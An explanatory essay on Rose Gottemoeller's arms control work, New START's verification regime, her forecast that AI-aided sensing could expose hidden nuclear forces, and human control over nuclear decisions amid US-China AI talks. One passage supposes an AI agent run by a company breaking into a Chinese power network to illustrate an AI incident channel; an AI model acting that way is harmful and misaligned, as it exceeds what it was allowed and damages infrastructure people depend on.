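# Rose Gottemoeller on nuclear arms control and its lessons for AI

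## Gottemoeller's career and how New START was verified

Rose Gottemoeller is an American diplomat who specializes in nuclear arms control, in which rival states agree to limit their weapons and give each other ways to check. She was the chief US negotiator of New START, the US-Russian treaty that limited long-range nuclear forces from 2011 until it expired on 5 February 2026, and later served as Deputy Secretary General of NATO. She has said little directly about artificial intelligence, and most of that concerns its effect on nuclear forces. The idea that nuclear treaties could be a model for agreements on AI itself comes mainly from other people. New START is a good test of that idea because its rules are public and it ran for some years with inspections and for some years without them.

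Gottemoeller worked on the US delegation that negotiated START I, the 1991 treaty that New START eventually replaced. According to *Rose Gottemoeller*, her profile at Stanford's CISAC, where she now works, she directed the Carnegie Moscow Center from 2006 to 2008, led the New START talks as an Assistant Secretary of State in 2009 and 2010, spent nearly five years as Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, and was at NATO from 2016 to 2019. In 2022 and 2023 she also sat on the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress set up to review US nuclear strategy. In *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on an “Arms Race 2.0”*, Gottemoeller (2025) said the commission had found that the United States would face two nuclear peers for the first time and that its programme of new missiles and submarines was necessary but not sufficient. She approved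 that report, and she supports both arms control treaties and building the new weapons on time.

### The limits and the checks

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed delivery vehicles (land-based long-range missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers), and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The third limit left room for empty silos and submarines under repair. Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). The report also explains that each missile counted as the number of warheads actually on it, while each bomber counted as one warhead regardless of how many it could carry.

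The warhead count under START I was far too high. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* cites the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, which listed over 5,900 deployed US warheads when the Pentagon's own figure was under 2,200. New START fixed this by counting actual warheads, but that made the number harder to check, because satellites cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

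Verification means gathering evidence about what the other side is doing and judging whether that side is keeping the agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, most of the evidence came from national technical means (a state's own satellites, radars and aircraft), and data exchanges and inspections then confirmed it. Each party promised not to interfere with the other's technical means, as Washington and Moscow had first done in 1972.

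Twice a year the two sides exchanged a full account of the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their forces. Between those exchanges they notified each other almost daily, through dedicated centres in Washington and Moscow, whenever weapons moved or changed status. Every missile and bomber carried a permanent identifier so that the other side could follow a single weapon through the records. A missile's identifier was on its first stage and repeated on its canister. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Type One inspections went to bases with deployed weapons, and Type Two inspections to places that held only non-deployed ones. A Bilateral Consultative Commission met twice a year to discuss complaints and make small changes to the rules. Mike Albertson, who took part in the negotiations, stresses this routine work, and argues in *What Does the Future of Arms Control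 Hold?* (2026) that a treaty supplies data and dialogue.

The checks were strongest in combination. If satellite images showed a missile leaving a base, a notification and the next data exchange were both supposed to reflect the move, and an inspector might visit and read the missile's identifier. A country that cheated would have had to keep all of these consistent.

### One inspection at a missile base

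The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out, almost minute by minute, how a US team inspected a Russian base with missiles in silos. The team already had Russia's declaration for the base, including a scale diagram, the coordinates of each silo and the identifiers of the missiles. The team flew to an agreed point of entry, where Russian officials examined its equipment, and within four hours of landing it named the base it wanted to see.

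Russia then had one hour to restrict activity at the base. No missile, or container big enough to hold one, could leave. Closed silo doors had to stay closed, and crews could not start mounting or removing warheads. At the base, the escorts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the Americans picked a missile.

At the silo, the team used a satellite receiver supplied by the hosts to confirm that it was at the declared coordinates. It watched the rim of the silo from no more than 50 metres away as the door opened, and the escorts had to show that no vehicle going in or out carried warheads. The Russians could then remove the missile's front section and drive it to a closed room while the inspectors kept the vehicle in sight. The inspectors checked the room first, then sealed or watched its exits while Russian technicians, out of view, put a cover over each warhead. The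 inspectors could measure any hard cover before it went on. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the covered shapes from five metres away or less and count them, and the total had to match the declared number. Afterwards, the team could search the room again for any uncounted warhead.

Front sections sometimes carry other objects, such as decoys. The escorts had to satisfy the inspectors that these were not nuclear, and could choose to do so with a neutron detector. They took two background readings at least 50 metres from the missile's front section and averaged them to get *B*. The threshold was *B* + 4√*B*, rounded up, so a background of 100 counts gave a threshold of 140. They then measured the object twice from close by. If the average was at or below the threshold, the object was accepted as non-nuclear. Random counts vary by roughly the square root of their average, so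 a non-nuclear object would almost never fail by chance. The hosts could also put up shields to keep neutrons from the real warheads away from the detector, so the test revealed nothing about them.

Each inspection counted the warheads on only one missile, but it was useful because Russia could not know in advance which missile would be chosen. The overall count came from Russia's declarations, and inspections tested whether those were honest. In a hypothetical case where one missile in five carried an undeclared extra warhead, a single random pick would expose the cheating one time in five, and five picks would expose it about two times in three.

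### Watching from outside

Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic, long before the treaty ended. When the United States gave notice of a new inspection in August 2022, Russia invoked a clause that temporarily exempted all its facilities (Korda, 2023, *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*). The State Department ruled in January 2023 that this refusal violated the treaty. President Vladimir Putin suspended implementation the following month, and by March the notifications had stopped too, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Gottemoeller (2025) writes in *Getting the Most Out of New START Before It Expires* that Putin suspended it in objection to US aid to Ukraine, and that the United States responded by halting its own implementation. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's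 ceilings.

From then on American officials had only national technical means, which limited how certain the State Department could be in its yearly findings. It judged that Russia was likely under 1,550 warheads at the end of 2022, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In mid-2023 it saw no significant activity above the limits. Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance* quotes the department's warning that its confidence would diminish over time if Russia kept withholding the checks. For 2024, the department had "high confidence" that Russia had not carried out large-scale activity above the limits. But it also found that Russia had probably been near the warhead ceiling for long stretches of the year and might at times have gone slightly over it, which it called a serious compliance concern.

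Gottemoeller quotes that finding in her December 2025 Senate testimony, in a footnote to her statement that Russia had not started a build-up beyond the treaty's limits. Two months later Gottemoeller (2026), in *Hearing before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, went further and said that technical means had allowed the United States to confirm that Russia's deployments were within all three limits. The 2024 finding supports her broader point that a large breakout would have been seen, but not her claim about the warhead limit.

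Silos, submarines and bombers are big, few and hard to hide, so satellites can do much of the checking on the limits of 700 and 800. But an extra warhead inside a missile that already has room for it isn't visible from outside. Outside observers can only estimate a range for the number of warheads, and that range widens as the last declared and inspected figures age. How much this matters depends on what a country could gain by cheating within the range. A handful of warheads on top of 1,550 would hardly shift the balance between the two countries, but the same uncertainty would be a much bigger problem in a treaty where a small violation could be decisive.

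### Predictability and its critics

Gottemoeller's main argument for such treaties is that they make an opponent predictable. In *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*, an essay for diplomats, Gottemoeller (2020) maintained that arms control is the only way to get stable and predictable deployments and the only way to avoid going bankrupt in an arms race. In her 2026 testimony, she argues that deterrence is stable when each side knows roughly what it has to deter, and that agreed limits, with checks, supply that knowledge. Without them, planners have to prepare for what the other side might have, and money that conventional forces need goes to nuclear weapons. Drawing on her negotiating experience, she adds that a treaty obliges the other party to answer when challenged, and that the challenge itself deters the Russians by showing them that the United States has noticed.

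Albertson supports this by comparing Russia with China. US officials know in some detail what Russia has, but they rely on estimates and rival theories for China, which has never exchanged data with them. The historical record is weak evidence that treaties cause reductions. Gottemoeller points out that deployed warheads fell from 12,000 on each side to 1,550 in thirty years of treaties, but she grants that unilateral decisions led to the destruction of most of the warheads themselves. Albertson describes New START as writing down a path both countries already thought they were on. This history fits a modest version of Gottemoeller's claim, in which treaties make a decline orderly and visible.

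Her critics' first objection is that Russia cheats. Greg Weaver counts at least nine arms control agreements that Russia has violated under Putin. In *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?* (2025), he concluded that it made no sense to prolong limits that Washington could not verify. Others thought the treaty's verification was too weak from the start. In *New START*, the Heritage Foundation complained that only two of START I's monitoring provisions had survived more or less intact. Gottemoeller, who oversaw the State Department's compliance reports for nearly eight years, accepts that Russia has cheated but answers that the United States detects violations and acts on them. US technical means detected Russian tests of a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the United States left that treaty in 2019.

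This answers only part of Weaver's objection, because a quiet addition of warheads is harder to detect than a missile test. Gottemoeller seems to recognize this, since she wanted Washington both to accept a one-year extension of the limits and to press Moscow to resume inspections and data exchanges before the treaty expired. Without those inspections and exchanges, neither country could have fully checked whether the other was keeping to the warhead limit.

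Critics also object that the treaty did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, its novel long-range systems, or any warheads in storage. Gottemoeller replies that the treaty was never meant to cover the short-range weapons, which the Senate wanted the next negotiation to address, and that the novel systems appeared after it entered into force. Both points are a fair defence of the 2010 text, but the gaps remain in 2026.

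The hardest objection concerns China, which has never accepted limits and may have 1,500 warheads by 2035. *Three Truths About the End of New START*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, calls for a larger and more varied US arsenal alongside a new approach to arms control. Gottemoeller agrees that the United States should prepare to load more warheads onto its missiles, but she disagrees about the timing. She thinks the country has years to respond, because China would have no reserve beyond its 1,500 warheads, while the US stockpile holds about 3,700. Releasing Russia from its limits now would force American planners to respond to two build-ups at once, and Russia has production lines ready to expand quickly. This is a good argument for keeping the limits for another year or two, but it leaves open how a two-party treaty could last once a third country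 has a comparable arsenal.

### Expiry

Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. President Trump told reporters it sounded like a good idea, but no formal answer followed, and in January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires," in an interview quoted by the Quincy Institute. The treaty expired on 5 February. According to a report that morning, the two governments had agreed to act in good faith and to discuss updating the treaty over the next six months. Later that day, according to Albertson's *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (2026), Trump announced that there would be no extension and that a new and improved treaty would replace New START. In a Foreign Policy for America statement (2026) issued the same day, Gottemoeller repeated her warning about facing Chinese and Russian build-ups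 at the same time. She was still "cautiously optimistic" about arms control, according to *What's the Future of U.S.-Russia Arms Control?*, a Carnegie Politika podcast on which she appeared after the treaty expired, and she had proposals ready for talks on reducing nuclear risks.

The ceilings were the most visible loss when the treaty lapsed. The promise not to interfere with the other side's satellites and other technical means of verification also lapsed, for the first time in more than fifty years. Gottemoeller had drawn attention to this less visible loss in her December testimony. Since 2023, the satellites and other technical means had been the only checks still working.

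## AI and the detection of hidden nuclear forces

The satellites that helped the United States check compliance with New START can also help an attacker find a rival's hidden weapons. Gottemoeller (2021) took up this danger in *The Standstill Conundrum*, which is still her most developed argument about AI. She predicted that better sensors, with AI to analyse their data, would let the major nuclear powers find one another's mobile missiles and submarines by the early or mid-2040s. None of them could then be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, a situation she called the standstill conundrum.

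### Why hiding matters

A second-strike force is the part of a nuclear arsenal meant to survive an attack and retaliate. Missiles in silos are at known locations, so the United States and Russia keep them on high alert, ready to launch as the other side's warheads arrive. Missiles on submarines don't need to be launched as quickly. Gottemoeller calls submarines an insurance policy, because even an attacker who destroyed every silo would still face missiles from the deep ocean. Russia and China have put more effort into mobile launchers, large trucks that carry long-range missiles and can hide in places like Russia's northern forests. It is also easier to send orders to a truck than to a submerged submarine.

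A secure second strike lets a country get by with fewer weapons. Britain and France sized their forces to get through Moscow's missile defences and never tried to match Russia's total. But American submarine missiles and Russian mobile missiles are also accurate enough to use in a first strike, which gives each country another reason to look for the other's missiles. Each has long suspected the other of trying to find them.

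### The 2021 forecast

Gottemoeller's forecast starts with the large satellite networks that companies were putting into low orbit. A network could photograph the same spot several times a day, including at night and through cloud, and detect what had changed. AI tools could sort the many images quickly enough for commanders to learn where a missile had gone. She uses "ubiquitous sensing" to mean many kinds of sensor in one network, with software to analyse the combined data. She thought that the imaging and analysis needed for targeting already existed in 2021, although real-time tracking did not. She expected Russia and China to lose the concealment of their mobile missiles in the foreseeable future.

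She was less sure about submarines. She had long doubted that anyone could make them easy to detect underwater, but progress in quantum sensing made her wonder. Quantum sensors use the behaviour of atoms to measure things like magnetic fields very precisely, and a submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the field around it. She asked whether such sensors could expose American submarines within 20 or 25 years, and wrote the rest of the essay on the assumption that they could.

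Other analysts had already argued that hidden forces were becoming easier to find. Gottemoeller believed she was the first to say that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France could all lose the ability to hide their nuclear forces at about the same time. She reasoned that they are competing for the same sensors and AI tools and will all keep up, so they will reach what she calls "transparency parity" together. The United States led in satellite imaging in 2021, but she expected that lead to be short.

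This claim is the least convincing part of the essay. Even with identical sensors, countries would not be equally exposed, because they hide their weapons in different places. By her own account, mobile missiles were already becoming easier to find, while the threat to submarines was speculative. Russia and China depend more on truck-mounted missiles, so they would probably lose much of their concealment well before the United States did.

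Gottemoeller expects "risky asymmetries" during the transition. A country that could find its rival's forces while its own stayed hidden would have a dangerous advantage, and the exposed country would be under pressure to use its weapons before losing them. She is more hopeful about the end point, suggesting that equal vulnerability among all states might be stabilizing because any extra missile a country deployed would immediately become a target too.

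But she also expects all nuclear forces to be on high alert by then, which would be a poor kind of stability. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) traces the classic theory of stability to the economist Thomas Schelling and his contemporaries. In that theory, neither side gains by striking first because the other side's weapons will survive. If both sides' weapons are exposed, a side can gain by striking first, and leaders may have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real.

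### Ways to respond

The military options Gottemoeller considers are all meant to help some nuclear weapons survive an attack. A country could use new cyber and quantum technology to improve its concealment and decoys, put active defences around its nuclear forces, interfere with the attacker's command systems, or build weapons that withstand more damage. She doubts that any defence can be leakproof, a problem that Ronald Reagan's Star Wars programme also faced. She writes that with enough defences, some weapons would likely survive to retaliate, but qualifies this with "Maybe." She still wants the United States to keep up in the technology race, because otherwise its forces could be exposed while other countries' forces were not.

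She also proposes three kinds of agreement. First, nuclear states could give one another's second-strike forces a sanctuary by pledging not to target them. Second, they could become more predictable by exchanging information about these forces, discussing how to keep them survivable and setting up secure links between leaders. She would also extend the old promise not to interfere with national technical means so that it covered the new sensors, which could help with verification. Third, states could limit some technologies and weapons, although she concedes that the history of technology control "is not encouraging".

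A pledge not to target these forces would be hard to check, because the patrols that hunt ordinary submarines can also find the ones that carry nuclear missiles. Keeping the pledge could also mean giving up some conventional advantage. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, quotes a study of China's missile submarines which suggests that Washington might have to do this, by limiting its operations against those submarines, to reduce the risk of nuclear use.

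Extending the promise of non-interference has a different drawback. It would make verification easier, but it would also protect the satellites that expose mobile launchers. Disabling satellites is one way a country might hide its launchers in a crisis, so protecting the satellites would make second-strike forces less safe.

### How certain an attacker would have to be

Gottemoeller grants that a disarming strike would be extremely hard to carry out. Hitting a large mobile force in real time might be impossible, and she thinks it "far-fetched" that widely dispersed attackers could all fire at exactly the right moment. But she argues that the United States has prepared for such a strike for almost 70 years without knowing how real the threat was, and that planners would treat doubts about second-strike forces the same way.

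Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. They argued this in a Foreign Affairs article, *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, and at length in an interview that 80,000 Hours posted in March 2026. They consider whether AI might let a country destroy all of a rival's weapons, cut off the orders to fire them, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

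Missile defence would remain difficult because decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. The effects of cyberattacks on command networks are harder to judge, but even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. For example, a British submarine commander who concludes that the country has been destroyed opens a letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to fire. An attacker trying to destroy the weapons themselves would have to hit every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at nearly the same time, and could never test the plan against the real targets.

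Finding all of a country's nuclear forces is hard even when each one is likely to be found. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker finds each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the probability for each submarine rises to 0.99, the chance is about 90%, and raising it to 99% would require a probability of about 0.999 for each. If the country also has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker finds each submarine and launcher with probability 0.99, the chance of finding all 110 is only about one in three, and the attacker would still have to destroy them.

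The detections may not be independent. If one piece of software reads the data from every sensor, a single good decoy or a corrupted set of training data could hide the whole fleet at once. In the extreme case, with the same 0.95 chance of finding each submarine, the attacker would find all ten 95% of the time and none of them the other 5%. Complete success is more likely than under independence, but failure leaves ten submarines instead of one or two, and Winter-Levy says that each could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also wouldn't know that the true figure was 0.95, since nobody can measure it without trying.

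Given these numbers, both sides of the debate can be partly right. A 60% chance of finding every submarine should deter an attacker, who would face a 40% chance of retaliation from at least one. It should also alarm the defender, who might have no submarines left. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly ask whether an attacker could be confident enough to strike, while Gottemoeller mostly asks whether a defender could be confident that its forces would survive. Her worry holds up even if no one ever becomes able to carry out a disarming strike. But in places she also writes that concealment will become impossible, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

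### Submarines and trucks

Most recent research on submarines goes against her forecast. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. Only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection. The gains were gradual, and Sanchez thought a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

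Stefanick reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years and beyond, partly because new sensors can protect submarines too. China and Russia keep their missile submarines fairly close to home, where they can more easily install and maintain equipment that detects American submarines hunting them. American missile submarines instead hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean.

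Quantum sensing has not yet given Gottemoeller much support. Horowitz (2026), in *China’s Undersea Strategy*, told a congressional commission that Chinese researchers had tested a drone-mounted quantum sensor that could help find submarines. China hopes to use such sensors in its "Transparent Ocean" network, which would run from the seabed to space and use AI to combine the data. Horowitz sees the network as a growing threat to American undersea superiority, particularly near China, but it is still in development, and he thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT thesis, points out the basic difficulty of telling whether a change in the magnetic field comes from a submarine or background noise.

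Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues dissented in *Transparent Oceans?*, warning that countering detection might be impossible in the 2050s.

Submarines can also become easier to find without deterrence collapsing. Winter-Levy points out that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. The vulnerability was also one-sided and lasted for years, whereas Gottemoeller expects parity.

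Her forecast for mobile missiles is better supported. The United States probably already collects more satellite and signals data than its analysts can review, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures to train software on. In most unclassified models, an attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so it doesn't need the exact location, and software that shrinks the area reduces the number of warheads required.

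The defender can cheaply enlarge that area again, for example with netting over roads, decoy trucks and faster driving. AI may help the defender as well. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that AI could make military deception more effective and so help deterrence survive.

### If defenders fall behind

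These countermeasures take time, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani say their conclusion could change if AI improves faster than defenders can adapt. A rival would notice a country filling the ocean with new sensors, but might not notice a sudden improvement in software that analyses data the country already has. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could undo the restraint that has held since the late 1950s. Winter-Levy expects testing, military planning and leaders' own caution to slow a country down even after a sudden breakthrough. That seems right, but the delays only help if they last longer than the rival needs to respond.

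A government might also act without near-certainty. US policy has long favoured damage limitation, or destroying as many enemy weapons as possible to reduce the harm they can do. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Most academic theorists reply that even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would be devastating. Better detection matters much more on the first view, and technical studies of sensors can't predict which view a president will hold in a crisis.

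Winter-Levy expects worried states to build more warheads, drive their launchers faster and let lower-ranking officers order a launch, all of which raise the risk of an accident even if no one attacks. Trinkunas and Lin have similar concerns in their introduction to a 2026 roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, the journal that published Gottemoeller's essay, although they also describe how a defender might fool an attacker's sensors. They add that an attacker might combine AI-assisted searching with precise conventional weapons, betting that the victim would hesitate to answer a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller's essay gives this danger little attention.

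### Conventional attacks and her 2026 article

Ukraine has already attacked nuclear forces with conventional weapons. In June 2025 it hid drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases and, by its own count, destroyed at least ten strategic bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all. Gottemoeller opens *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, her June 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, with this operation. Russia had warned that such an attack could bring a nuclear response, but it retaliated with conventional drones and missiles. She also cites Iran's attack on Israel's Dimona reactor in March 2026 and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. She concludes that the threat of nuclear retaliation is losing its power to prevent conventional attacks.

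The article, which Kritik Bakis reposted in full, does not update her 2021 forecast. It mentions AI once, as something that may increase the risk of accidental escalation, and never mentions the standstill conundrum. The Russian bombers were at known bases, so the attack on them provides little evidence of whether AI can find hidden weapons. Gottemoeller writes that neither the United States nor Russia could carry out a fully disarming strike on the other, and that this still keeps them cautious.

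Gottemoeller recommends more mobile nuclear systems and cheap air defences around nuclear bases. Mobility makes sense against drones aimed at a known airfield, but the recommendation is in tension with her 2021 view that Russia and China would lose the ability to hide their mobile missiles in the foreseeable future.

Her proposed pledge has also changed since 2021, when she wanted nuclear states to promise not to target second-strike forces. She now wants a promise, eventually open to every country, not to attack nuclear power plants or military nuclear facilities, even with conventional weapons. Her model is the agreement between India and Pakistan, which exchange lists of protected nuclear facilities every New Year's Day. Exchanging lists works for fixed sites, but listing the locations of submarines and mobile launchers would reveal where they were hidden.

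## Human control of nuclear weapons and steps to build confidence

AI could also affect nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors, computers and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller has asked questions about this but does not seem to have published a detailed position. She has said much more about how to deal with a rival that refuses limits, but those proposals concern nuclear weapons, and applying them to AI is an inference.

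### What she has said about AI in command

In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller asked whether new technologies would inform leaders better in a crisis or overwhelm them with information, and whether autonomous systems would threaten the human role in managing conflict. At worst, she thought, leaders might take nuclear risks they would otherwise have avoided. She left these questions open. Brad Roberts and his team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had just reviewed the literature and found a counter-hypothesis for every hypothesis about how the new technologies would disrupt stability.

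Jessica Cox and Heather Williams had argued in 2021 that armed forces would inevitably use AI, so governments should use it to improve early warning, support decision-makers and reduce bias in war planning. Gottemoeller credited them with considering the benefits, which she thought had to be balanced against the downsides.

Gottemoeller has said little more about AI since then. Her Senate testimony in December 2025 and February 2026 does not mention AI by name, although in February she told senators that nobody yet understands whether new technologies will disrupt nuclear stability or help sustain it, and that the United States should discuss them with its adversaries. In her June 2026 article, apart from the remark about accidental escalation, she writes only that AI is transforming decision-making in warfare. The published summaries of her 2026 interviews with Carnegie Politika and the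 Lowy Institute (*The nuclear arms race nobody is talking about*) do not mention AI. The Hoover Institution describes her 2026 book as an account of US-Russian cooperation after the Soviet collapse.

In the June article, Gottemoeller writes that Putin evidently came close to using tactical nuclear weapons early in the invasion of Ukraine, to stop a rout of his troops. Advice from his military leaders seems to have held him back, along with public pressure from China and India and probably private pressure from Washington. She draws no lesson about AI from this. But if she is right, part of the value of having a person decide is that other people can talk that person out of a nuclear strike. Persuasion takes time, and AI that sped up a crisis would leave less time for that.

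### Risks first, limits later

China will not discuss limiting or reducing its nuclear forces, but Gottemoeller thinks it is more open to talking about nuclear risks. She would therefore start with the risks and use practical projects to build technical understanding and trust. She expects this to help later negotiations on limits succeed. If a government refuses formal talks, her 2021 essay recommends trying every other channel, including leaders' meetings at the G20, talks between military staffs and unofficial "Track 2" meetings between experts from both countries.

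Her first project concerns nuclear testing. The major powers observe a moratorium on nuclear tests but may disagree about what it permits. The experiments that are hard to classify are those in which scientists compress a little nuclear material with ordinary explosives. In a subcritical experiment, each fission causes on average fewer than one further fission, so the reaction dies out. If the average is 0.9, one initial fission leads to about ten in all. If the average goes above one, even briefly, the reaction grows, and the experiment is a nuclear test by the American standard. From a distance, a very small test can be almost impossible to tell from a subcritical experiment.

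Gottemoeller wants American, Russian and Chinese scientists to carry out subcritical experiments together and measure them with shared instruments. Britain and France could join, and eventually India and Pakistan. She would start with private technical discussions about what each country thinks the moratorium allows.

Her model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet teams visited each other's test sites and helped conduct and measure a nuclear explosion at each. The experiment was meant to settle how to monitor the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, a 1974 agreement that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. The Americans favoured burying a cable near the bomb and measuring how fast the shock wave crushed it, which reveals the size of the explosion, while the Soviets favoured seismic readings. The two countries could compare the methods by measuring the same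 explosions both ways. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with new verification rules.

This is a good precedent for joint technical work, but it doesn't quite fit the order she recommends. The two countries had agreed on the limit 14 years earlier, and the experiment helped them make it verifiable. It doesn't show that joint experiments will lead a country to accept limits it has so far refused. China's interest in talking about risks might lead to limits, or it might be a way to avoid them.

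Gottemoeller's other immediate priority is to discuss with Russia and China how each country can defend itself against drones and missiles without making the others doubt their ability to retaliate. She suggests that countries share information about the defences they are building, and isn't asking for a new treaty limiting missile defences.

She has also proposed a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center linking Washington and Beijing. The United States and Russia already have such centres, and used them to send each other notifications under New START. Their staff exchange messages routinely, unlike leaders, who use a hotline in an emergency. In her December testimony, she listed the centre among several steps a summit might produce, and cited her April 2025 Foreign Affairs article, *Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet*, as the source of the idea. The other steps included a Chinese promise not to undermine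 New START's limits and a ban on weapons that attack from a partial orbit.

She gave three reasons why President Xi Jinping might agree. He had accepted a series of meetings with Trump in 2026, China had for the first time shown willingness in a white paper to explore nuclear "transparency", and Chinese experts at unofficial meetings had begun to explain their country's build-up. She conceded that the white paper's meaning was unclear and that nobody should take the experts' explanations at face value. This suggests that China might talk, but it is only weak evidence that China would accept a permanent centre.

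The United States tried something similar early in 2026, when it gave Russia, China and the other recognised nuclear powers detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, as the Arms Control Association reports in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Chatham House was pessimistic about the May summit and titled its article *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026).

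### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The United States and China have made more visible progress on AI than on nuclear limits. Meeting in Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, saw this as a sign of growing international consensus. He interprets the principle as covering both the order to launch and its execution.

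In September 2026, Trump and Xi added a dialogue for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

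The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement, since most military decisions aren't nuclear, but it may require less, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

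These are all confidence-building measures, which reduce misreading without limiting weapons. They resemble the early stages of Gottemoeller's approach to nuclear talks, although she has not made the comparison. The incident channel most closely resembles her risk reduction centre. Messages between the US and Russian centres were useful under New START because the treaty specified which events required a notice and what the notice had to contain. Neither government defined an AI incident in its announcement or said who would have to report one.

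Suppose an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese power network. The US government could use the channel to tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack, but Chinese officials would have little reason to believe this if the channel had never been used for anything else. Regular reports of small incidents, which officials could check against their own information, would give them some basis for trust. But the reports might also reveal weaknesses that the other country could exploit, so governments would probably share fewer than they should.

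### Where human control begins

A promise that a person will make the final decision does not cover most of the steps before it, so it could be kept even if a president received a mistaken warning from AI. Satellites and radars detect something, software checks whether it looks like a missile, and officers combine the reports and judge whether an attack is under way. Others prepare options for the president, who may have only minutes to choose. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how information is processed, verified and presented.

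Even an accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a warning system catches 99% of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. An alarm on an ordinary day would then have only about a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the daily chance of attack might be one in 1,000, an alarm would have about a 91% chance of being real. Software that cut false alarms to a tenth would raise the ordinary-day figure to about 9%. That is a real improvement of the kind Cox and Williams hope for, but most alarms on ordinary days would still be false.

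A sensible response to an alarm depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning to be false partly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real American attack to be much larger. If AI also wrote the intelligence summary that leaders used to judge how hostile the other country was, they would have much less independent knowledge to check the alarm against.

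In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that current AI could amplify leaders' psychological blind spots, accelerate escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Gottemoeller asked a similar question about information overload in 2021. A 2025 study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) grew out of its advisers' related concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient, because AI can make the information people rely on less reliable.

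American policy already goes somewhat further than the statement with China. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* quotes the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and analysis, but its scope still depends on which actions count as critical. Software that filters out sensor noise may seem routine, but it could also filter out important information.

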